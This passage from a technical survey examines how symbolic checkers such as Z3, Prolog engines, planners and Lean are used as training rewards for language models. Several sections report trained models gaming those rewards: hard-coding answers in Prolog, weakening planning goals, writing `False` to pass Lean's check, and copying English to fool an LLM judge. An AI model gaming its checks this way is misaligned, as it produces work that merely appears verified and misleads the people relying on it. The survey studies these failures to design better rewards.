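Conditions 2 and 4 together mean that Clara must succeed, and condition 3 then means that Ben must fail. Anna can do either, so the answer is yes.

If the model leaves out condition 4, the encoding allows all three scientists to fail, which the puzzle forbids. The solver still finds a solution and the answer is still yes, so a reward for the answer alone can't detect the error.

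Sun and Meel's reward adds up four parts:

| Part | Score |
|---|---|
| The answer is in a readable format | 0.1 |
| The last solver call runs and uses the required solver | 0.1 |
| The answer | 1 if right, 0 for "I don't know", slightly below −1 if wrong |
| The encoding is equivalent to the original formula | 1 |

The solver Z3 tests whether the two formulas are equivalent. In one rollout, the model left out condition 1 and still earned the full 2.2, because conditions 2 and 4 imply it. An encoding without condition 4 would earn only 1.2.

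This is the most direct way to separate a right answer from a right encoding, but it requires a reference encoding and a list of which event each variable stands for. The puzzle dataset supplies the list.

Sun and Meel trained a 9-billion-parameter model with the DAPO variant of GRPO, using groups of eight, and then removed parts of the method. Each result is an average of three runs.

| Training | Right answers | Equivalent encodings |
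|---|---|---|
| Full method | 97.2% | 94.0% |
| No reward for the encoding | 91.2% | 80.6% |
| No choice of required solver | 97.0% | 93.9% |
| No SFT first | 54.9% | 48.1% |

Without the reward for the encoding, at least 10.6% of all responses had the right answer but not an equivalent encoding, compared with 3.2% with the reward. The reward also raised accuracy by 6 points.

The first three rows fit the coin-toss model closely. Without the reward for the encoding, 19.4% of encodings were not equivalent. If half of those gave the right answer, accuracy would be 90.3%; the measured accuracy was 91.2%. The run without SFT doesn't fit, because the same calculation gives 74%.

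Some correct answers had no real encoding. Without the reward for the encoding, the model sometimes only imported Z3 and printed a message, which still earned the 0.1 reward for a working solver call.

The score of 0 for "I don't know" discourages pure guessing, since a coin toss averages slightly less than 0. It does little to discourage wrong encodings that happen to produce the right answer. A model that writes wrong encodings half the time still answers correctly 75% of the time, so it averages about 0.5 by answering and 0 by abstaining.

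For each puzzle, the training program picks which of five solvers the model must use. When Sun and Meel removed this rule, the model sent over 99% of its calls to Z3. Accuracy on the original type of puzzle hardly changed, but on a separate collection of 36 puzzle types it fell from 59.9% to 52.7%.

### Sorting right answers by their support

Ganguly, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sequent-Prover*, use Z3 to select training examples rather than to compute a GRPO reward. Their main concern is encodings that seem to prove a conclusion but don't.

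To test whether a conclusion follows from some premises, a program uses the solver to search for a case in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. If no such case exists, the conclusion follows. But every conclusion passes this test if the premises contradict each other. For example, if an encoding states that Rex is a dog and, by mistake, that Rex is not a dog, no case satisfies the premises. Ganguly and colleagues therefore count a conclusion as proved only if the premises can all be true together.

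They had a larger model, DeepSeek-V4 Flash, attempt each training problem several times without seeing the answer. A program then sorted the attempts:

- *Gold* attempts have the right answer and a working encoding that is non-trivial, uses the content of the problem and gets a verdict from Z3.
- *Silver* attempts have the right answer but weaker support.
- *Rejected* attempts are mostly wrong, unfinished or malformed.

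There were 10,785 gold attempts, 464 silver and 2,995 rejected, so only about 4% of the right answers in the gold and silver groups had weak support. The share with a wrong encoding could be much higher, because the check that an encoding uses the content of the problem only looks for matching text and doesn't test whether the logic is right.

The smaller models first learned from the gold attempts through SFT, then trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which takes pairs of attempts and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one. The better attempt was gold and the other was silver or rejected. Across 37 benchmarks, this raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 85.6% to 97.0% and the share of problems it solved in all four attempts from 64.1% to 91.7%.

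Ganguly and colleagues also compared several kinds of training data for this model on five hard benchmarks.

| Training | Average accuracy | All four attempts right |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on final answers only | 40.7% | 12.6% |
| SFT without the checks on content and triviality | 58.3% | 40.3% |
| SFT on gold attempts | 58.5% | 40.9% |
| SFT on gold attempts, then more SFT | 59.1% | 44.0% |
| SFT on gold attempts, then DPO | 60.3% | 43.9% |

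Learning from the solver work helped far more than learning from answers alone. The extra checks on the encoding added only 0.2 points, which is unsurprising if few correct answers fail them. The checks might improve the encodings without changing the answers, but this is hard to confirm because the researchers used the same checks to select the training data and measure the results.

### Credit for valid steps

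*Logic-Verified GRPO* rewards the reasoning instead of the finished encoding. Z3 checks each step separately, and the reward is higher when more of the steps are valid. A correct answer reached through several invalid steps therefore earns less than the same answer reached through a sound derivation.

The study trained a 3-billion-parameter model on two sets of logic problems. GRPO improved overall accuracy by 8 to 10 points whether it used the step reward or rewarded only the outcome. The main difference was on problems where the right answer is "unknown" because the premises neither prove nor disprove the conclusion.

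| Training | Accuracy on "unknown" conclusions |
|---|---|
| None | 41.7% |
| GRPO with a reward for the outcome | 38.9% |
| GRPO with a reward for valid steps | 55.6% |

*Logic-Verified GRPO* describes this as better calibration, meaning that the model more often recognises when it has no proof. The explanation is plausible because a reward for steps penalises an invented proof even if the final guess is right. But the percentages correspond to 15, 14 and 20 correct answers out of 36, so the difference could come from as few as six questions.

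### Prolog programs that only state the answer

School maths problems have numerical answers, so a wrong program rarely gets the right number by luck. But the model can solve the problem in ordinary text and then write a program that just states the answer.

A Prolog program consists of facts and rules, from which an engine derives answers to queries. *The Interpreter as Teacher* (Pennino, Raimondi and colleagues) gives an example in which the program's only fact is `shoe_budget(104)` and the query is `shoe_budget(X)`. The engine returns the correct answer, 104, without doing any reasoning.

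Mellgren, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2025), in *Training Language Models to Use Prolog as a Tool*, tested whether a richer reward prevents this. They used GRPO to train a 3-billion-parameter model on 1,750 maths problems with three rewards:

- The basic reward checks the number that the program returns, the Prolog syntax and the layout of the response.
- The second reward adds credit for similarity to a reference program, in meaning and in the names of its predicates (the relations that a program defines).
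- The third reward adds credit for structure and cuts that credit by 80% if the program simply states the answer. It also shifts weight from format to correctness during training.

A program counts as structurally valid here if it defines a predicate besides the main one and contains an arithmetic constraint. The table gives accuracy, then structural validity, on 375 problems for four versions of the instructions. The model had up to 20 attempts at each problem, ending with the first attempt that returned a number.

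| Instructions | Basic reward | Plus similarity | Plus structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 85.3% / 0.3% | 84.5% / 0.3% | 82.9% / 0.0% |
| Fixed layout with numbered steps | 89.9% / 1.6% | 84.5% / 3.2% | 83.7% / 89.6% |
| Every number as a named predicate | 66.9% / 94.7% | 73.6% / 92.5% | 62.4% / 90.4% |
| Review the reasoning before writing code | 88.5% / 1.3% | 88.3% / 0.3% | 87.7% / 91.5% |

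The most accurate model almost never wrote a structurally valid program. According to its logs, it reasoned in ordinary text and used Prolog only for the last calculation. Mellgren and colleagues call this reward hacking and conclude that developers have to trade accuracy against programs that people can audit.

Judging by the last row of the table, the trade-off can be very small. With instructions to review the reasoning first, the structure reward raised structural validity from 1.3% to 91.5%, with only three fewer correct answers out of 375. The loss was much larger with the fixed layout, especially when the model had a single attempt and accuracy fell from 85.3% to 64.3%.

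With the minimal instructions, the structure reward had no effect on structure. The model probably wrote so few structured programs that GRPO had almost none to reinforce.

The experiment can't isolate the effect of each part of the reward, because all three versions check the answer and the syntax, and the third adds several things at once. Structural validity describes only a program's form, so a structurally valid program can still encode the wrong calculation.

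*From Reasoning to Code* (Pennino, Raimondi and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward with four possible values for correctness, plus separate points for layout.

| Result of running the program | Reward |
|---|---|
| Right answer | +1 |
| No answer within 5 seconds | −0.1 |
| Syntax error | −0.5 |
| Wrong answer | −1 |

They explain that they penalize syntax errors more than timeouts to encourage code that runs. But code that runs and gives a wrong answer scores lowest. If three programs in a group of four give wrong answers and the fourth never finishes, the unfinished program gets the same advantage as a correct program would in its place.

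Their ablations keep these values fixed and vary two other parts of the training. The table shows pass@4 on GSM8K for a 7-billion-parameter model after 1,500 steps.

| Training | No example in the prompt | One example in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.7% | 81.4% |
| GRPO | 66.7% | 67.2% |
| GRPO with a reward for longer reasoning | 78.0% | 85.6% |
| The same, without the penalty for drifting | 88.2% | 89.3% |

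With ordinary GRPO, the model's responses shrank to about 41 tokens. Pennino and colleagues attribute this to the penalty on drifting from the original model, which they say stopped the model from learning an unfamiliar style of programming. The length reward, which favours roughly 90 to 130 tokens of reasoning, made the responses longer again. No part of the reward penalises programs that merely state the answer, which the smaller models often wrote, so higher scores don't necessarily mean better encodings.

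### A reward computed from arguments

*Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (Freedman, Dejl et al., 2026) applies a similar approach to claims that may be true, false or uncertain. The model writes arguments for and against a claim, and a second model gives each argument a score between 0 and 1. A fixed formula combines the scores into the strength of the claim, also between 0 and 1. The verdict is "false" if the strength is at or below a threshold $\alpha$, "true" if it is at or above a higher threshold $\beta$, and "uncertain" in between.

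They train the model that writes the arguments with GRPO. If $v$ is the strength, the reward for a claim that is actually true is

$$r = \begin{cases} 100 & \text{if } v \ge \beta \\ 200 \times \dfrac{v}{\beta} - 100 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The reward therefore grows with the claim's strength until the verdict is right. For a false claim, it grows as the strength falls, and for an uncertain claim it is highest in the middle. With thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6, for example, the rewards are:

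| Correct verdict | Strength 0.3 | Strength 0.5 | Strength 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0 | 67 | 100 |
| Uncertain | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| False | 100 | 67 | 0 |

Like other graded rewards, this one can separate the rollouts in a group even when every verdict is wrong.

This design guarantees that the arguments and their scores determine the verdict, so they explain it faithfully, but it doesn't guarantee that the arguments are true. The model still earns the full 100 if it supports a true claim with false but high-scoring arguments. It could also learn to guess the verdict first and then write weak arguments for the other side.

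On two datasets, the method did better than earlier argument-based methods and was competitive with models that predict the verdict directly.

### A planning problem that is too easy

A stored answer at least catches some wrong encodings. In *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model without stored answers. The model reads a planning task in ordinary language and writes a full PDDL specification, including the rules for each action. The basic reward is 1 if the planner Fast Downward finds a plan within 60 seconds and 0 otherwise.

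When VAL checks a plan, the rules are fixed in advance. Here the model writes the rules too, so the planner can only confirm that the model's own version of the task has a solution. Suppose block A stands on B, B stands on C, and the goal is to have A and B on the table. The planner would also succeed if the specification:

- asks only for A to be on the table,
- lets a block move while another stands on it, or
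- starts with both blocks already on the table.

All three mistakes are worse than random luck because they make the problem easier. An easier specification is more likely to earn the reward, so training can push the model towards it.

To measure this, Zhang and colleagues compared the goals, objects and actions in each specification with a reference. They used this comparison only for evaluation. The table shows averages across four planning domains.

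| Method | Planner finds a plan | Specification is also faithful | Unfaithful share of solved tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted GPT-4o | 35.5% | 28.3% | 20.4% |
| Training on planner success alone | 39.8% | 25.6% | 35.7% |
| Full method without the Judge | 44.1% | 29.4% | 33.3% |
| Full method | 70.8% | 66.3% | 6.4% |

Training on planner success alone produced more solvable specifications than prompting GPT-4o, but fewer faithful ones. The trained model's most common error was weakening the goal, which accounted for 38% of its unfaithful specifications.

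In the full method, one model plays three roles. The *Actor* writes the specification. The *Judge* gives it a score $s$ between 0 and 1, which predicts whether the planner will succeed. If the planner fails, the *Editor* reads the error messages and makes up to five repairs. Training uses PPO, and the rewards for the Actor and the Editor are

$$R_{\text{Actor}} = b_0 + 0.3\,s \qquad\qquad R_{\text{Editor}} = b_T - 0.1\,T$$

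where $b_0$ is 1 if the first specification is solvable, $b_T$ is 1 if the final one is, and $T$ is the number of repairs. Two repairs that lead to success earn the Editor 0.8. The repairs raised the share of solved tasks from 46.2% to 70.8%.

It is less clear why the specifications became so much more faithful. The Judge learns only from the planner's results, so a perfect Judge would score every solvable specification 1, faithful or not. The actual Judge gave faithful specifications an average of 0.76 and solvable but unfaithful ones 0.48, perhaps because unfaithful specifications look more like the ones that fail. At those scores, the Actor's reward is about 1.23 for a faithful specification and about 1.14 for a solvable but unfaithful one, a small difference that exists only because the Judge is imperfect.

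Zhang and colleagues also argue that sharing about 95% of the parameters between the roles limits reward hacking, because a change that helps the Actor exploit its reward would usually disrupt the other two roles. But those roles also learn from planner success, so a change that makes specifications easier to solve wouldn't necessarily disrupt them.

Two of the reported results also seem to conflict. On a version of Blocksworld with disguised names, the model without the Judge wrote faithful, solvable specifications for 13% of tasks in one comparison, while the Actor and Editor without the Judge solved none in another. The Judge may well help, but the size of its effect is uncertain.

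## Deciding whether two formal statements mean the same

Sometimes the user wants the translation itself, such as a rule written in logic or a theorem stated in Lean. Researchers call this kind of translation *autoformalisation*. There is no final answer for a solver to compute, so the checker has to decide whether the model's statement means the same as a reference statement.

Take the sentence "every P is Q". In first-order logic, which has predicates such as $P$ and quantifiers such as "for all" ($\forall$) and "there exists" ($\exists$), the usual translation is

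$$\forall x\,(P(x) \to Q(x))$$

A model might instead write the contrapositive, $\forall x\,(\neg Q(x) \to \neg P(x))$, "everything that isn't Q isn't P", which means the same as the reference even though the text is different. Or it might write $\forall x\,(P(x) \land Q(x))$, "everything is P and Q", which is wrong even though it differs from the reference by only one symbol. For any single object, the formulas compare as follows.

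| P | Q | Every P is Q | Contrapositive | Everything is P and Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true | true |
| true | false | false | false | false |
| false | true | true | true | false |
| false | false | true | true | false |

The contrapositive agrees with the reference on all four rows of the truth table. The wrong formula agrees on two, so a checker that counts matching rows would give it half credit.

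### How hard the question is

For propositional formulas, which have no quantifiers, a program can always decide whether two formulas are equivalent by checking every row of the truth table. But the number of rows doubles with each extra variable, and 30 variables give more than a billion. The problem is coNP-complete. A single row on which the formulas differ proves that they are not equivalent and is quick to check, but no known method confirms equivalence quickly in every case. Solvers still handle many large formulas well in practice.

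Equivalence in first-order logic is undecidable, meaning no program can settle every case. A systematic search for a proof will eventually find one if two formulas are equivalent, but it may never end if they aren't.

Equivalence of general SQL queries is also undecidable, but here a program can always confirm that two queries differ, by trying larger and larger databases until it finds one on which they return different rows. If the queries are equivalent, the search can go on forever.

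### Searching for a counterexample

A solver such as Z3 can test two formulas $\varphi$ and $\psi$ by searching for a situation in which exactly one of them is true. In symbols, it tries to satisfy

$$\neg(\varphi \leftrightarrow \psi)$$

Two formulas are equivalent if Z3 proves that no situation makes one true and the other false. No such situation exists for "every P is Q" and its contrapositive. If the reference is "every P is Q" and the model writes "everything is P and Q", Z3 can return a world with one object that is neither P nor Q, where the reference is true and the model's formula is false.

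Vossel, Mossakowski and Gehrke (2025), in *Advancing Natural Language Formalization to First Order Logic with Fine-tuned LLMs*, use this test to evaluate translations, with a limit of 10 seconds per pair. They accept a translation only if Z3 finishes the proof in time, so a timeout can produce a false negative but never a false positive.

Differing names are a bigger problem. Z3 treats a predicate's name as only a label, so it treats `Doctor(x)` and `Physician(x)` as unrelated. Vossel and colleagues therefore also ran the test after pairing predicates with similarly spelled names. The table gives results for their best model, which has 11 billion parameters and was trained with SFT.

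| Test | Translations accepted |
|---|---|
| Identical text | 35.8% |
| Equivalent according to Z3 | 38.8% |
| Equivalent after pairing similar names | 54.8% |

Allowing for differences in logical form added only 3 points, while allowing for differences in names added another 16.

*Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026) points out that pairing names by spelling is fragile. This method doesn't pair `Doctor` with `Physician`, and it could accept a formula with the opposite meaning by pairing `Increases` with `Decreases`, which differ by only two letters.

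Renaming also can't help when two translations represent a sentence using different objects and relations. Brunello and colleagues give the example "Every student passed some exam". One formula uses a predicate `Passed(x, y)` that relates a student to an exam, and another uses a single predicate `PassedSomeExam(x)`. Both are reasonable, but the second doesn't represent exams as separate objects, so no pairing of names makes the two equivalent.

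They recommend giving the model the permitted predicates and their meanings, then using logical equivalence as the only measure. Results from Vossel and colleagues support this. When they trained the same model with the right predicate names in the prompt, Z3 accepted about 70% of its translations. Adding irrelevant names to the list reduced this by only about one percentage point.

### The equivalence test as a reward

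Brunello and colleagues recommend logical equivalence for evaluation but consider it unsuitable as a training objective because it is all-or-nothing. Sun and Meel's reward for logic puzzles casts some doubt on this objection, since it included a full point for an equivalent encoding. *Worst-Case Symbolic Constraints Analysis and Generalisation with Large Language Models* (Koh, Noller and colleagues, 2025) provides a cleaner test, because almost all of its reward depends on equivalence.

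Their task is to describe the inputs that make a program run for as long as possible. For a version of the sorting program Quicksort with three inputs, the reference condition is

$$in_0 \le in_2, \quad in_1 \le in_2, \quad in_0 \le in_1$$

which means that the list is already sorted. The first inequality follows from the other two. A model that leaves it out is still right, and the equivalence test accepts the shorter answer where a text comparison would not.

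Conventional tools can find such conditions for small inputs, but the number of paths through the program grows exponentially with the input size. The model therefore takes the conditions for several small inputs and predicts the condition for a larger one. The program fixes the variable names, so the naming problem doesn't arise.

Koh and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model using GRPO with groups of 16. The model earns 0.9 if Z3 proves its condition equivalent to the reference, plus 0.1 for the response format. The trained model solved 41.1% of 671 test problems from 20 Java programs. The standard instruction-tuned model of the same size solved 9.8%, and models from the same family with 14 and 32 billion parameters solved 46.6% and 69.9% without this training.

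A sparse reward may have worked here because success wasn't very rare at the start of training, so many groups of 16 probably included both successes and failures. The study didn't include SFT or a text-matching reward for comparison, so it doesn't show that the model learned more from the equivalence test than it would have from a simpler comparison. Some problems may also be easy to match. In one printed example, the condition is identical at all four smaller sizes, so copying it is probably enough.

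### Scores for being nearly right

An early alternative, from Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2023) in *Harnessing the Power of Large Language Models for Natural Language to First-Order*, gives partial credit by comparing truth tables. It ignores the quantifiers and treats each predicate as a true-or-false variable. The score is the share of rows on which the reference and the prediction agree. In the paper's example, the reference states that every country in the EU is an EU country, and the prediction omits the condition of being a country. The two formulas agree on 7 of 8 rows, so the score is 0.875.

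Their reward was 0.7 times the truth-table score plus 0.3 times BLEU, a measure from machine translation that counts overlapping sequences of tokens. They used it with PPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model to correct GPT-3.5's translations. The average truth-table score on expert-written sentences rose from 0.730 after SFT to 0.849. But the reward consisted mostly of that score, so the increase doesn't show how many more translations were right.

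Brunello and colleagues identify two reasons why the truth-table score tends to be too high. The score ignores quantifiers, so it can't distinguish "everyone is a student" from "someone is a student". It also pairs the predicates in whichever way gives the highest score. If the reference is "every dog is an animal" and the model writes "every animal is a dog", pairing `Dog` with `Animal` and `Animal` with `Dog` gives the reversed claim a perfect score.

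The next table compares four candidate translations of "every P is Q". The truth-table column uses the best-scoring pairing of names, which a quick search might miss. The BLEU column counts every symbol and bracket as a token and uses sequences of up to four tokens.

| Model's formula | Right? | Truth-table score | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\forall x\,(\neg Q(x) \to \neg P(x))$ | Yes | 1 | 0.58 |
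| $\forall x\,(P(x) \land Q(x))$ | No | 0.5 | 0.76 |
| $\forall x\,(Q(x) \to P(x))$ | No | 1 | 0.68 |
| $\exists x\,(P(x) \to Q(x))$ | No | 1 | 0.91 |

BLEU ranks the only correct formula last. Yang and colleagues' mixture would give that formula 0.87 and the one with the wrong quantifier 0.97.

Even without quantifiers, partial credit can reward a model more for writing a contradiction than for getting half of a statement's conditions right. Vossel and colleagues give an example in which the reference has four conditions, $A \land B \land C \land D$. A translation that contains only $A$ and $B$ agrees with the reference on 13 of the 16 truth-table rows, but a formula that is always false agrees on 15.

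Jiang and Zhu (2025), in *A First-Order Logic–Based Alternative to Reward Models in RLHF*, found that the original score often paired predicates inaccurately. They say their corrected version gives scores 1 to 2 points lower, but for the three models they scored both ways, the drops were 1.7, 2.6 and 3.8 points. They used the corrected score and BLEU as rewards in a variant of GRPO that also trains the model to imitate the reference. The corrected score rose from 85.0 after SFT to 87.4, though part of that gain may come from the extra imitation.

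Other recent work rewards text overlap without testing the logic. Ping, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Low-Altitude UAV Natural Language Navigation via Signal Temporal Logic Specification Translation*, trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model to turn instructions for drones into temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" and "eventually", with time limits. Their GRPO reward adds up a BLEU score for text overlap, a score for valid syntax, and two scores for the format and length of the reasoning.

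The finished model matched the reference exactly on 98.0% of the test instructions, after a program put both formulas into a standard form. This doesn't show that BLEU measures meaning well. SFT without worked reasoning already reached 93.3%, so the model's formulas were usually right or nearly right before reinforcement learning began. When the reference is the most natural way to write the formula, rewarding resemblance to it does little harm.

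Scoring by text overlap is riskier where wording varies. "Always stay out of the zone" and "never enter the zone" can produce formulas that use different operators but mean the same thing, and BLEU would penalise one of them. An equivalence test looks feasible for this task because, over a fixed number of time steps, "always" is a long "and" and "eventually" is a long "or". The study's trajectory planner already expands formulas this way, so a solver could check whether two expanded formulas are equivalent.

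### What type-checking leaves open

In Lean, the model can write a theorem's statement and put the placeholder `sorry` where the proof would go. Lean then *type-checks* the statement, confirming that every name exists and that the parts fit together (for example, that no set appears where a number should be). This check needs no reference, but it doesn't establish whether the statement means what was intended.

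*StepFun-Formalizer* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the gap between passing type-checking and having the right meaning with a problem about buying at least 550 donuts. They are sold by the dozen at \$7.49, and the lowest possible cost is \$344.54. One model used a function that doesn't exist in Lean, which type-checking catches. Another wrote a statement in which \$7.49 is the price of a single donut. That statement also had a type error, but fixing it would leave a valid theorem about the wrong price, with a true minimum of over \$4,000.

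*AIPROVER* (Jana, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark of research-level theorems on which 61.8% of the best agent's statements passed Lean's check but only 11.2% had the right meaning.

### BEq and the trouble with true theorems

Two Lean statements can be logically equivalent without meaning the same thing. The natural test is whether each can be proved from the other, but any two theorems pass it, because Lean can prove each from the axioms alone without using the other. In this sense, "2 + 2 = 4" is equivalent to "there are infinitely many primes". A powerful prover would therefore accept far too many pairs of statements with different meanings.

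The standard test, BEq (bidirectional extended definitional equivalence), accepts only certain kinds of proof that two statements are equivalent. Wu and colleagues use the strict version.

1. Lean assumes the first statement by accepting `sorry` as its proof.
2. The tactic `exact?` searches automatically for a short proof of the second statement.
3. The program confirms that Lean accepts the proof and that the proof really uses the first statement.
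4. The program swaps the two statements and repeats the test.

The model's statement passes only if both directions succeed. Step 3 prevents a true but unrelated theorem from passing just because it is easy to prove. Such a weak search can miss equivalences that need several steps of algebra. A later version, BEq+, keeps the two-way test but uses a wider range of Lean's automatic tactics, so it accepts more correct translations.

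Wu and colleagues used strict BEq as a 0/1 reward for a 7-billion-parameter model. They trained it with GRPO and dynamic sampling on about 5,800 problems with reference statements, and allowed up to 60 seconds for each BEq test. Over 450 steps, the average reward rose from 0.232 to 0.347. The share of test translations that passed BEq rose from 25.8% to 30.3%.

This gain is real but modest. The test average matches the final scores on the three benchmarks only if they are weighted by size, so it depends heavily on the largest, which has 61% of the problems and resembles the training data. The final scores were 38.3% on that benchmark, 25.1% on the second and 5.2% on the third, which covers combinatorics.

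The training reward also stayed low for problems whose reference statements the model had already seen during SFT. Some of the failures may be correct translations that BEq can't recognise, but the study doesn't estimate how many. It also doesn't include a run with a different reward.

BEq can also be used without a reference. Wu and colleagues had an existing model translate each problem 16 times, grouped the translations that were equivalent under BEq, and picked one from the largest group. On the benchmark closest to their training data, this raised the share of correct translations from 35.1% to 45.9%. They selected examples for SFT in the same way.

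### Credit for part of the meaning

Jana and colleagues score a theorem's meaning as 0, 0.5 or 1, which allows partial credit. Their system, AIProver, translates the theorem and its proof into Lean, so Lean's kernel also has to check the proof. The reward combines the results of several checks, including the meaning score.

| Result | Meaning 0 | Meaning 0.5 | Meaning 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |
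| Fails type-checking | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Type-checks, proof incomplete | 0.15 | 0.325 | 0.50 |
| Type-checks, proof complete | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.90 to 1 |

An unfinished proof of the right theorem earns more than a complete proof of an unrelated one, but less than a complete proof of a theorem that is half right (0.50 versus 0.60). The model might therefore earn a higher reward by slightly changing a hard theorem until it can prove it.

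With a two-way test such as BEq+, an obvious meaning for the middle score is that one statement proves the other but not the reverse. For example, "Everything is P and Q" implies that every P is Q. Half credit for such a statement seems fair, because it is about the right subject but claims too much.

Giving credit for one direction also creates two loopholes. A trivially provable statement, such as "1 = 1", follows from any reference, and a false statement, such as "1 = 2", implies any reference. A model could earn half credit with either one without translating anything. Wu and colleagues require the proof to use the other statement, which helps with the first loophole but doesn't close the second, because a proof that starts from "1 = 2" does use it. A checker could also try to disprove the model's statement, or give no credit for one that Lean can prove or refute by itself.

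AIProver started with a model of 119 billion parameters and raised the share of problems with a semantically correct solution in four attempts from 15.7% to 36.7%. It also used another form of training and an automatic search for better agent software, so how much of the gain came from the graded reward is unknown.

### Rewards without a reference translation

Writing reference translations takes expert work. *FormaRL* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) avoids the need for them by combining two checks. Lean type-checks the formal statement, and a language model judges whether it agrees with the original problem. The reward is 1 if both checks pass and 0 otherwise. Training with GRPO on this reward requires only the text of the problems, and Huang and colleagues used just 859 problems.

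They also trained models with one check at a time, and each model found a way to exploit the check it had.

| Reward | Passes Lean's check | Passes the language model's check | What the model learned to write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean's check only | 100% | 0% | The claim `False`, whatever the problem |
| Language model's check only | 0.27% | 74.66% | The original problem in ordinary language |

A model could pass the Lean check alone by writing `False` as the statement, with `sorry` in place of the missing proof, and it could pass the meaning check alone by copying the original wording, which isn't Lean. Using both checks blocks these shortcuts, and the model learned to translate. On textbook problems outside the training data, a 7-billion-parameter model produced an acceptable translation for 33.6% of problems within 16 attempts, compared with 21.2% after SFT on 25,200 pairs. With a single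 attempt, the scores were 9.6% and 7.5%.

Those results also depend on a language model's judgement. When people reviewed a sample of statements that had passed Lean's check, they accepted 38.8%, while the model that scored the tests accepted 50.4%, so at least 23% of the statements it accepted were wrong. The gap was about as large for another translator that hadn't trained on this reward, which Huang and colleagues reasonably take as a sign that the trained translator hadn't learned to exploit the judge.

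Still, the paper's example from the model trained with both checks is wrong. The theorem is supposed to assume that the imaginary part of a function $f$ is constant. The Lean version assumes only that if two values of $f$ are equal, their imaginary parts are equal. That is true of every function, so the Lean version is missing a condition the theorem needs.

*Online Reinforcement Learning for Autoformalization* (Sorg, 2025) also found that rewarding type-checking alone leads to valid but empty statements. Its reward combines type-checking with BEq or BEq+ where references exist. A second version of the reward needs no paired data and scores similarity with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. GRPO raised the best model's share of first attempts that type-check from 17.3% to 26.0%, but BEq and BEq+ scores improved only modestly.

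Another way to do without references is *cycle consistency*, which means translating the Lean statement back into ordinary language and comparing the result with the original. In *Improving Lean4 Autoformalization via Cycle Consistency Fine-tuning*, Shebzukhov (2026) used a frozen model for the return translation and rewarded similarity between the embeddings of the two texts. The reward did not include Lean's check.

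GRPO with groups of eight raised the average similarity from 0.513 to 0.669 on problems like those in training, and from 0.422 to 0.561 on problems from the Putnam mathematics competition. But the same return translator and embeddings produced both the reward and the test score, so a model that learned to exploit them would improve on both without translating any better.

Shebzukhov found that when the supposed Lean code looked like ordinary language, the return translator sometimes repeated the original problem word for word, which earned a perfect reward. Without Lean's check, the model in *FormaRL* found nearly the same shortcut. Shebzukhov proposes adding that check to the reward, which would stop the model from passing off English as Lean. The check wouldn't catch valid Lean with the wrong meaning, which could still score highly if the return translator guessed the intended problem.

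## How checkers err and how models exploit the errors

Most of the checks described so far can produce false positives, false negatives or both. The harm from these errors depends on how often the model succeeds and whether the errors follow a pattern that training can reinforce.

### When most rewarded outputs are wrong

Suppose the model solves a prompt with probability $p$, and the checker accepts a share $a$ of wrong outputs and rejects a share $b$ of right ones. The success rate that the training program observes is

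$$p(1-b) + (1-p)a$$

The first term is the share of outputs that are right and pass, and the second is the share that are wrong and pass. With $p = 0.01$, $a = 0.02$ and $b = 0$, the observed rate is $0.01 + 0.0198 = 0.0298$. About two-thirds of the rewarded rollouts are wrong, even though the checker gives the right verdict on 98% of outputs.

| True success rate | Observed success rate | Wrong share of rewarded rollouts |
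|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51% | 2% |
| 10% | 11.8% | 15% |
| 1% | 3.0% | 66% |
| 0.1% | 2.1% | 95% |

False positives can also make training look healthier than it is. At a true success rate of 1%, this checker gives mixed rewards in 21.5% of groups of eight, compared with 7.7% for a perfect checker.

### Which way checkers err

The survey by Gupta and Joshi shows that whether a checker tends to accept wrong answers or reject right ones depends mostly on what it checks and who wrote it. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, a rule-based comparison with the reference answer rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model acting as judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. Software tests also tend to accept wrong code. An automated search found a wrong repair that passed the tests for 28.5% of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench Verified,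 a benchmark of software repairs.

Reference answers also introduce errors. One study in the survey found annotation errors in 62% of a sample of text-to-SQL questions. When the annotation is wrong, even a checker that compares queries perfectly with the reference can reject a correct one.

A checker's error rate during training may differ from the rate measured beforehand. One checker that worked without reference answers rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's.

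### Why random errors mostly slow learning

An error is random if its chance depends only on whether the output is right or wrong. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse this case using the quantity

$$J = 1 - a - b$$

$J$ is a right output's chance of a reward, $1-b$, minus a wrong output's chance, $a$. If $J$ is positive, training favours right outputs even when most of the rewarded outputs are wrong, as with the lucky encodings of logic puzzles. If $J$ is zero, the reward carries no information about correctness, and if it is negative, training favours wrong outputs.

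With large groups, the average advantage of a right output exceeds that of a wrong one by

$$\frac{J}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}$$

where $q$ is the observed success rate. In the example with $p = 0.01$, the gap is 5.8, compared with 10.1 for a perfect checker, so the model learns at about 57% of the speed. At a success rate of 50%, the same checker slows learning by only 2%. Random false positives therefore matter most on the hardest prompts.

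In this theory, random errors change how fast the model learns but not the performance it eventually reaches. Real runs have limited budgets, so slower learning can still produce a worse model. According to Gupta and Joshi, Rad and colleagues' coding model scored 20.8 when trained with a clean checker. With $J = 0.3$, it scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives.

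Results from other experiments in the survey differ on how much noise is safe. One 7-billion-parameter model reached 72.0% on MATH-500 when the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed, compared with 75.9% without noise. Another model collapsed at 30% noise, although $J$ was 0.4, a value at which the theory predicts only slower learning.

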